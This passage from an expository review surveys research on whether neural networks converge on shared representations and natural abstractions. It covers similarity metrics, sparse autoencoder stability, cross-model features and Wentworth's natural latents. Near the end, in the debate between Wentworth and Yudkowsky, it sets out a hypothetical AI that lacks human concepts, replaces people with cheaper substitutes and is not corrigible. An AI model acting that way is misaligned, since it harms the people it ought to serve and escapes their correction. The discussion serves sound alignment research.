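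The shuffled scores must go through the same search for the best layers as the real score. When Gröger and colleagues instead corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, the score for random data still rose with model depth. When the correction included the search, the score stayed at zero for random data and still detected shared signals that they had added on purpose.

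They then repeated the comparison of Huh and colleagues on the same 1,024 image–text pairs, using 12 language models and 17 vision networks, which gave 204 pairs of models. The layers had up to eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Comparing video networks with language models gave the same pattern, at least for the larger video networks.

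The networks placed the same inputs close together, but the distances between those inputs differed. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because if all distances match in two networks, each input must also have the same neighbours in both.

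### How much the networks agree

The overlap can be small even when it correlates strongly with capability. Shi and colleagues measured it on captioned photographs. With 256 photographs, a typical vision network and language model had a neighbour overlap of 0.091, or slightly less than one neighbour in ten, compared with a chance level of 10/255, or 0.039. With 16,384 photographs, the overlap was only 0.0085, but this is about 14 times the chance level for a set of that size.

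Koepke and colleagues had reported a similar collapse on larger sets and concluded that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to a change in what the score measures. The ten nearest neighbours of an oak may be trees of any kind in a set of 256 photographs, but a set of 16,384 may contain so many oaks that a high score requires the networks to place the same ten closest to this one. The overlap was roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set.

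Both accounts are consistent with a vision network and a language model agreeing on broad groups of inputs but much less on fine distinctions. Networks with more in common also agree more on the fine distinctions. For copies of one small language model trained from different random starting points, the overlap hardly fell as the set of inputs grew.

### Whether the correction removes too much

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues argued that the correction could have removed the trend in CKA, because the highest real score and the highest chance score may come from different layers. Suppose the best match between a small language model and a vision network scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.35 because one of its other layers has a very high effective dimension. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so the larger model now scores lower,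 although its best-matching layer may be no worse than the small model's.

They tested this on four families of language models. For each family, they calculated the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with the vision networks.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

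The trend disappeared, reversed or weakened in the three families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. When they used a version of CKA whose chance level is zero for every pair of layers, the correction barely changed the trend.

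This is a good reason not to treat the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 as proof that global convergence is absent, but it isn't strong evidence that global convergence is present. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so even a perfect ordering could easily be due to chance. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. With Huh and colleagues' preparation, the mid-depth trends for BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With a simpler one, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The −0.92 for neighbour overlap is also a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis, since neighbour overlap is its main evidence.

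### Neighbours and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that ignores distances with global scores that use them, so the difference in results could be due to either locality or the use of distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with a global score that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. If the inputs were towns, this tree would be the shortest road network connecting them all. A set of 1,024 towns needs 1,023 roads, and the score is the share of roads that two models' networks have in common.

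On the same 204 pairs of models, this score also rose with capability after the correction. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or road if the two networks disagreed about its length. The weight was

*w* = exp( −|log *D_A* − log *D_B*| / *τ* )

where *D_A* and *D_B* are the two lengths, each divided by a typical large distance in its own network. In this formula *τ* sets the strictness. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when *τ* is 1 and 0.39 when *τ* is 0.1. The average neighbour score fell to 86% of its original value at the first setting, 39% at the second and 6% when *τ* was 0.01, and the tree score fell almost in step. Some fall was inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower the score. The more informative result is that the rise with capability also flattened.

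You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them. The global part of this conclusion is doubtful because the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these local links made up about 88% of those the networks shared. The remaining links agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they agreed more in larger models.

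The networks disagree about which of two distances is larger, not only about scale. Shi and colleagues tried to convert one network's squared distances into the other's with a straight line, and then with any curve that kept them in order. The curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than the straight line did, so no simple conversion between the scales would make the distances match.

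### Untrained networks

Networks can also have similar representations for reasons unrelated to learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions with random weights.

Part of both CKA figures is probably due to chance, because the comparison used raw CKA with only 800 inputs. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and the chance level for that measure, which used five neighbours, was below 0.01.

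Usama and Chang attribute the agreement between untrained models to the transformer architecture the models share. The models also receive the same text, and even with random weights, they will probably represent two problems with many words in common as more similar than two unrelated problems. The permutation correction does not remove this effect, because shuffling the problems eliminates it from the baseline, so it is counted as real agreement.

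Usama and Chang somewhat overstate the result when they take it to mean that training pushes models apart, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. The hypothesis is about what happens as trained models become more capable, and two trained models that agree about oaks may do so for a better reason than two untrained ones. But the result shows that researchers can't credit a high similarity score to learning without an untrained baseline. This is less of a problem when comparing pictures with captions, since a picture and its caption have no pixels or words in common for random weights to preserve. Running that comparison with untrained networks would be an easy check.

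Usama and Chang split each trained model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics. Someone hoping to find familiar concepts in a model would want the opposite, for models to be most alike where they understand most.

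### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev and colleagues suggest what the networks might be converging on. They assume that each thing has a small number of attributes, that networks largely share the list of possible attributes, and that a representation is approximately a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute the thing has. An oak might have "plant", "tall" and "leafy", and a pine might share the first two. The directions and weights differ between networks, and each network adds some noise. If the noise is small and the directions are nearly perpendicular, things with many attributes in common end up close together in every network, though the exact distances vary with the weights. This would explain why neighbours match better across networks than distances do.

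To test the idea, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from image, text and combined models. The sparse features usually had higher neighbour overlap than the original activations, especially between images and text. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models for the same kind of input. Subtracting each model's average activation also increased the overlap for every pair. These results fit the account, but the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and sparse autoencoders have known faults, such as features that respond to several unrelated things.

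They also found that language models agree more about common words than rare ones. Disagreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*f*, where *f* is the word's frequency. Statistical error shrinks in the same way as sample size increases, so the models behave as if each had made a noisy estimate of the same quantity. However, a word's frequency measures how often people write about a thing rather than how common the thing is in the world.

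### World models

Networks that predict what will happen next in an environment test the natural abstraction hypothesis more directly, because the hypothesis is about what a system needs for prediction. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained such networks in five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a pile of loose grains. Each network had a ready-made vision component, which stayed fixed, and a predictor, which learned how actions change the scene. The vision components were several sizes of DINOv2, plus SigLIP, MAE and ResNet. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are transformers with different training objectives, while ResNet has an older, convolutional design.

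Li and colleagues used a predictor built on the smallest DINOv2 as the reference because it planned well in most environments. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors built on SigLIP and MAE came to share more neighbours with it in most environments. After one round, the overlap between predictors was usually lower than the overlap between their vision components, but it often rose again as the predictors learned, so the similarity was not simply carried over from the vision components. With longer training, the overlap sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

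The ResNet predictor's structure remained different from the others'. In some environments, the predictor may not have been good enough for the hypothesis to apply, since it succeeded at only 26% of the block-pushing tasks. But its structure was also clearly different in the maze, where it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 predictors. This is a small piece of evidence that architecture affects what a competent system learns.

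Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small trained adapter between them. In the maze, these hybrids succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. In a harder environment with a wall, DINOv2 followed by SigLIP succeeded 62% of the time, but MAE followed by DINOv2 succeeded only 2% of the time and MAE followed by SigLIP never did, although the original MAE model had succeeded more than half the time. Two networks can therefore move towards the same neighbourhoods and still be unable to use each other's information, at least through a simple adapter.

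### The shared-data explanation

All these networks learned from material that people made or selected. People photograph dogs more often than patches of gravel, and they write captions in human categories. Models could therefore agree mostly because they learned the same human habits, and only a little because of the world itself. *An Ontology of Representations* gave this rival explanation without much evidence from models.

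A language model trained only on text and a vision network trained only on images have no training files in common, so shared files can't explain any similarity between their representations. But the same people decided what to write about and what to photograph, so the two collections may have similar patterns.

Theory doesn't settle the matter, because the standard account of convergence is itself about data. Huh and colleagues suggested that some networks learn representations whose inner products approach

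⟨*f(x₁)*, *f(x₂)*⟩ = log [ *P(x₁, x₂)* / (*P(x₁)* · *P(x₂)*) ] + constant

The fraction measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. An ideal learner with enough capacity reaches this result under certain training objectives, but the probabilities are those in its training data. Bangachev and colleagues object that these probabilities may differ between datasets and between images and text, and that it is unclear why the result should apply to ordinary language models.

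Shi and colleagues simulated pairs of idealised learners with different objectives and the same source of data. With up to 2²⁸ examples (about 270 million), none of the 96 pairs ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in the same order. With 2³⁴ (about 17 billion), 94 pairs did, although the distances themselves still differed. A shared source of data is therefore enough to make learners agree on which inputs are close together, whether the patterns in the data come from nature or from human habits.

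Usama and Chang cite a 2025 experiment by Zeyu Li and colleagues as evidence that overlap between datasets and tasks makes models more similar. This partly supports the rival explanation but doesn't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, which also predicts that systems will agree more when they have learned about the same things. The world-model results don't distinguish between the explanations either, because all the predictors shared an architecture and training environments, and their vision components had learned from human photographs.

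To separate them, an experimenter would have to make human categories differ from the structure of the world, which is possible in a simulation. Suppose objects move and break according to their mass and stiffness, but the simulated people talk only about colour and ownership. One group of networks trains on pictures that these people chose, with captions in their categories. A second group trains on recordings from cameras and touch sensors that move at random. None of the networks uses a component already trained on real photographs.

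The experimenter would then show both groups the same new scenes and measure the neighbour overlap for networks of increasing size and for an untrained baseline. If the world drives convergence, both groups should increasingly sort objects by mass and stiffness. If shared human data drives it, the first group should keep sorting them by colour and owner, and the overlap between the groups should stay low even as networks within each group agree more. The pictures would have to contain enough motion for the first group to learn about mass. The experimenter should also check that both groups can predict new events well, since the hypothesis applies only to networks that can.

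Until someone runs an experiment of this kind, the shared-data explanation remains a serious possibility. If it is correct, that would matter more for future systems that learn mainly from their own experience than for systems that always learn from human data, which would acquire human categories either way.

### What similarity scores show about natural latents

Similarity scores can show that two networks organise inputs alike, but not what the shared organisation is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state is active whenever a person sees a dog, and occasionally when she sees a horse in poor light. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes inaccurate, or represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always accurate.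 The same question could arise about a state that two networks share. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state.

Usama and Chang found some evidence that models may make little use of the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct also worked on other models, but its 66% accuracy was only slightly above the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Because the signal was weak to begin with, this result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a general pattern.

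A natural latent has to satisfy mediation and redundancy, and neither CKA nor neighbour overlap measures either condition. To test for them, a researcher would have to choose observables, such as two halves of a scene, extract a candidate latent from a network, and measure its mediation and redundancy errors. Neighbour overlap between models makes it more plausible that such latents exist, since inputs that share a latent may well end up close together, but it doesn't identify any of them.

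A low CKA score doesn't rule out translation. Suppose Alice's network stores one yes-or-no fact about each scene, coded as +1 or −1, and Bob's stores that fact and 99 others, coded the same way and all independent of one another. Alice's fact can be read directly from Bob's network, so translation from his network to hers is perfect. But over a large number of scenes, the CKA between the two networks is only 1/√100, or 0.1.

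A high score doesn't guarantee translation either. If both networks store 100 such facts and share 99 of them, CKA is 0.99, but the one that Bob's network lacks could be whether the scene contains a tree.

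## Whether models hold the particular concepts that people use

Similarity scores don't show whether a network has a concept of a tree, so a developer who wants an AI to protect trees has to look for that concept directly. A probe can find a concept, but only one that the researcher thought to label. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders instead, which produce a long list of candidate concepts without labels.

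### How sparse autoencoders extract features

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. Pythia-160M, a small language model, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 768 numbers at every layer. An autoencoder might learn 32,768 features for one layer and rewrite the activations *x* for each token as a weighted sum of them:

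*x* ≈ *b* + *z₁d₁* + *z₂d₂* + … + *z_F d_F*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature in the 768-dimensional space, each *z* measures how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Nearly all the *z* values are zero. For the word "oak" in a sentence about autumn, the few active features might represent trees, seasons and nouns.

The autoencoder's encoder calculates the *z* values from *x*, and its decoder adds up the directions. Training adjusts both so that the sum is close to *x* while few features are active. The older ReLU design penalises total activity, and the newer TopK design keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the sum.

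Training starts from random numbers, set by a "seed", and two runs with different seeds list their features in different orders. To compare the runs, researchers pair features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For example, if feature A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.2 with B2, pairing A1 with its closest partner, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65.

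This works only for two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model. Different models have different activation spaces, so researchers run both models on the same text and pair the features that are active on the same tokens.

### How many features recur

If a model has a definite list of concepts and the autoencoder finds it, a second run with a new seed should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder vectors and comparing decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

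Only 42% of the features were shared. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% of the features were shared.

Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Shared features scored higher on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in the other run was active on fragments of words. A researcher who trains one autoencoder and finds no feature for trees therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the concept.

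More training data makes the features of sparse autoencoders more consistent between runs, but good performance on other measures doesn't show that there was enough data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations of Gemma-2-2B nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their features strictly matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that enough data eventually makes the features agree, provided that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. If equally good solutions contain different features, more data can't ensure that runs agree.

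Two features with similar directions can also do different things, because they may be active in different places. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on the vision networks DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from a layer, recorded how the network's final output changed, then did the same with the matching feature from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an autoencoder with random directions.

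By Li's formula for the difference between two features, the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. If two features are active on exactly the same parts of every image but their directions have a cosine of 0.7, their contributions to the layer differ by 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the first feature's squared contribution, even at the relative strength that minimizes the difference. That is twice what Li allowed. Li's rule for predicting a pass from decoder directions required a cosine of 0.96.

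### Whether the instability belongs to the model or the tool

Paulo and Belrose compared two autoencoders on a single model, so differences between models can't explain their result. The autoencoder's design also matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. They then tried other designs on the same layer.

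| Design | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cut-off for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU design had almost no unstable features, though it reproduced less of the variation in the activations. These percentages are not comparable with the 42% of Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser test that compared only decoder directions and let several features match the same one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a 2026 paper on making features more consistent, reports both the looser and the stricter count.

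The features that recur also contribute more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing sets of these stable features with removing sets of unstable ones four times as large, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time for unstable features and 11% of the time for stable ones. Descriptions of the stable features more often involved phrases and meanings.

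Some of the instability may arise because a set of related concepts has no preferred axes. Two surveyors can agree about every point in a field even if one uses north and east as axes and the other uses north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features, 80 of which pointed in unrelated directions while the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Each of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was partly consistent across runs.

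In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run also occupied largely the same region as those from another. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial case, because the region spanned about 60% of the available effective dimensions, and regions that large overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

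Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced almost no stable features, so the stable ones in the trained model reflect something it learned. Automatic descriptions would not have revealed this difference, since many features of the random network also received high scores.

The instability therefore comes mainly from the tool, since a different design removes most of it without any change to the model. But if the model has no preferred axes for some concepts, any tool that represents each concept as a single direction will give arbitrary directions for them. Eisenstat's theory of condensation also allows for this, since two perfect condensations must agree on collections of latents but can differ on individual latents. A developer might then find that a model has a definite region for plants but no single direction for "tree".

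Separately trained models can differ in ways that a better autoencoder would not remove. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on the same mathematical tasks. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

### Features shared across language models

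In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared related models, such as the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs that shared no word among their most activating tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

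They then tested whether the remaining features were arranged similarly in the two models. One score, SVCCA, measures how well linear transformations can align the two models' feature directions. For one pair of middle layers in the Gemma 2 models, it was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random. A stricter score, based on the distances between features, was only 0.195, though this was also far above chance. Comparisons of how networks represent inputs also find less similarity when they are based on distances.

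Groups of features for familiar subjects were also similar across models. Between two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had a similarity score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs, and 126 features for the calendar scored 0.65, compared with 0.07. Between two generations of Gemma, however, the score for countries could have been due to chance.

These results show that related models share some human concepts and arrange them similarly. They don't show how much of the models' ontologies is shared, because the scores cover only the one-fifth of pairs that passed the filters, and one filter required the features to respond to the same word.

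Ognev, Vasson and colleagues took a more direct approach in *SharedSAE* (2026). They trained one autoencoder for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared one list of features. For half of the training steps, they selected the active features using all four models jointly, and for the other half, they used one random model to select the features for all four. They also trained the autoencoder to reconstruct one model's activations from another model's features.

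The shared list explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, only slightly less than the 83.1% explained by separate autoencoders. Of the 128 features most active in each model on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four models. Descriptions that fit features in one model also fit them in another, though only about 17% of the features had a shared description clear enough to test.

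Models that shared a feature could use it differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each feature responded to the text in its description and how strongly it pushed the model's output towards related words. Across pairs of models, these scores had correlations of 0.52 and 0.48. A feature for trees could therefore be active on the same sentences in two models but affect their answers differently.

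The training pushed the models towards common features, which partly explains their agreement. In a better test, Ognev and colleagues froze the list and then attached a new model by training only its encoder and decoder. These explained 97% to 98% as much variance as a separate autoencoder would have. The method also worked for a Qwen model with a partly different architecture. But all these models learned from human text, so the shared-data explanation applies here too.

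### Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero avoids the problem of shared data because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Chan and colleagues mention human chess concepts in AlphaZero among the evidence for natural abstractions. But chess is a narrow domain with exact rules, and AlphaZero and human players have the same goal in it.

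In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human players seemed not to have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

The researchers started from positions where AlphaZero had considered several continuations and judged one clearly better. For each concept, they looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored higher along the better continuation than along the worse ones, using as few units as possible. To test whether the concept could be taught, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if this student then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. Finally, they kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from activations on AlphaZero's games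 than from activations on human games, which suggested that these concepts were new to people.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts without help. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set.

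The grandmasters' improvement supports the claim that general-purpose systems can learn natural abstractions they have not yet encountered, like the person who sees snow for the first time. The evidence is limited, because only four players took part and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. They may also have learned a rougher lesson, such as to consider quiet moves for longer, rather than the concept inside the network.

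The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker network had already learned from examples, so the study provides little evidence about concepts that failed this check. The participants were also among the best players in the world. A developer who wanted to understand an unfamiliar concept in an AI's model of biology might need someone equally expert in biology, and would have no measure of success as clear as the one in chess to check the lesson against.

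### What a model can put into words

People might learn a language model's concepts more easily if the model could name them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) studies the part of a model's activity that the model can report. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a change in an activation would affect the model's later output and averages this effect over many contexts (Bownds, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes with each input. The lens shows which concepts the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

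Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. These representations are weaker than much of the model's other activity but still affect its answers. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Lan and colleagues also found that models match each other most closely in their middle layers, so these may be a good place to look for shared human concepts.

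Much of what the model does happens outside the J-space. When researchers prevented Claude from using this space, it still held normal conversations, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but it could no longer do more complex reasoning. The activity outside the J-space may contain human concepts, such as those linguists use to describe grammar. It may also contain unfamiliar concepts, or patterns that don't divide into concepts at all, and the lens doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

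The J-space is weak evidence for natural abstractions, because the method identifies concepts through their effect on words. It will mostly find things that people have words for, whether or not these make up most of the model's ontology. But the experiments on France show that the model uses the same concept for several different tasks, which a probe can't show. A developer who wants a goal to refer to the model's concept of a tree needs that concept to work in a similar way.

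### Tests of the theory itself

None of these studies measured the quantities in Wentworth's definitions. His own experiments on trained networks were small. In the summer of 2022, he used his early definition, which was based on information at a distance, to run what he called relatively simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The checks gave him some guidance about the theory, but he published no result that others could evaluate.

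In 2023, Chan and colleagues complained that there had been no major tests of the hypothesis, and added that ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks share concepts. Wentworth replied that he ran experiments only when they would help him find the right definitions, not to produce defensible proof for an academic audience. He said he had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. It was hardest to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing when it tested the details he was still unsure of.

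This was a reasonable answer in 2023, when his definitions still depended on infinite limits and one of his main proofs had failed. A careful experiment on the wrong definition would have taught him little. Jenner agreed that too much concern with precision can lead researchers to the wrong questions, but warned that people can also think about important problems for years without producing results others can use. The answer is less convincing now that natural latents have a settled definition with errors that researchers can measure in bits.

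Nobody appears to have published a direct test of natural latents in a large trained network. Kirchner's experiments with condensation scores on small language models come closest, but they concern a related theory.

The stable features of Gerasimov and colleagues would be a good place to start. A researcher could take a feature that seems to mean "this article is about trees" and treat the two halves of each article as the observables. If the feature applies to 10% of articles, its entropy is 0.47 bits. If she can tell whether it applies from either half alone, with a 1% error rate, the redundancy error is at most 0.08 bits, which is fairly good.

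Mediation would be much harder to satisfy, because two halves of an article about trees also share an author, a style and the names of particular places, none of which the feature covers. The researcher could first train several language models, from different seeds, on artificial articles whose halves share only a known list of subjects. She could then measure both errors for each model's features and check whether one model's features determine another's as closely as the theorem predicts.

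## Whether human values are natural abstractions

A developer who found a feature for "tree" in a model would still have to make the model care about trees. In *Alignment By Default*, a post from 2020, Wentworth asked whether something like this could happen without special effort, if companies simply kept training networks on more data and kept whatever worked. He thought it was plausible but unlikely. The argument needs four premises:

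1. Models trained to predict the world represent the things people care about, such as trees, friends and health.
2. They also represent human values themselves, in a form simple enough for later training to use.
3. Training on human feedback makes the system pursue what that representation describes, rather than something that only correlates with it.
4. The system keeps pursuing it as it learns more and helps to build its successors.

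Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that predictive models end up with a simple representation of human values and, if they do, a 10–20% chance that later training makes use of it. He put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These numbers are guesses, but they imply that the later training is much more likely to fail than the models are to lack the representation.

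### Inputs to values and values themselves

A simulation of every molecule in a person would predict everything she did, so in a sense it would contain her values, but nobody could point to them. The same is true of the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest, yet real neural networks often represent trees with a single unit or direction. Wentworth's explanation is that real networks can't pass along that much detail, so they rely on short summaries. He expected them to summarise people in the same way.

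An obvious objection is that human values are an assortment of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replied that trees are also a product of evolutionary accidents, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction because we can learn a lot about other trees by studying one. He compared values to branching patterns, since each is one component of the information that objects of a certain kind share, rather than an object itself.

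He later separated values from their inputs, the things that people's values are about. He became more confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, and gave this a probability of at least 85%. He said that his original 70% had been for the inputs plus the natural abstraction hypothesis in general, but the post had given that figure for the values themselves, so the 85% is for a more modest claim. He was less sure that values are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

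Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the post, agreed about the inputs. His example of an unnatural concept was "head or thumb, but no other body part". Anyone can form this concept when asked, but neither brains nor image networks seem to use it. He suspected a continuum between concepts like this and concepts like "tree".

Byrnes thought that "human values" could mean two things. The first is whatever an ideal philosopher would endorse after extremely long reflection. He doubted that this was a natural abstraction, because he could see ten examples of it and not recognise them. The second is what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. A model trained on human language will have that concept whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but the concept is full of contradictions. Byrnes would not want to live with an AI that maximised "human values" as people use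 the phrase in the average YouTube video. He expected that it would produce a lot of showy virtue and group loyalty, and little improvement in anyone's life.

This is a serious problem for the second premise, because the concept models are most likely to have is not the one developers would want a powerful system to pursue. Recent language models' skill at discussing ethics doesn't solve the problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that the hard part is finding a concept that remains worth pursuing when a powerful system pursues it as far as it can. In his view, the hard part was never working out that someone should phone for help when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Others think he underestimates how many moral subtleties GPT-4 already grasped.

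Values may also be natural only in a particular environment. One participant in these debates expected a learner that studied modern people, but not one that studied animals or medieval people, to find something like modern human values as a major pattern in its data. The hypothesis allows for this, just as it allows for people who have never seen snow to lack the concept. A model that learns from modern text has the right environment, so the argument is not weakened if models agree because they share training data. That explanation would weaken the argument if later systems learned mostly from their own experience.

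### Concepts that depend on the mind using them

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tried to find the source of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Wentworth's best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter.

Wentworth then considered what would follow if the hypothesis failed completely. An AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words meant to the person giving them. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would keep whatever fitted its own concept of a human, and it might replace people with something that took fewer resources to maintain. Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable in such a world. He put the probability that Yudkowsky was basically right on this point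 at 10–20%.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was less sweeping than the position Wentworth had described. He expected some overlap between human and AI concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised if an AI had something like the concept of an electron. He expected less overlap in concepts to do with action, and the least in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no general concept of "easy to understand" and instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

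Other commenters asked why values should be considered reflective. One answer was that people care about their own pleasure and pain and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only wanted less blue in the universe would have a goal that made almost no reference to the robot.

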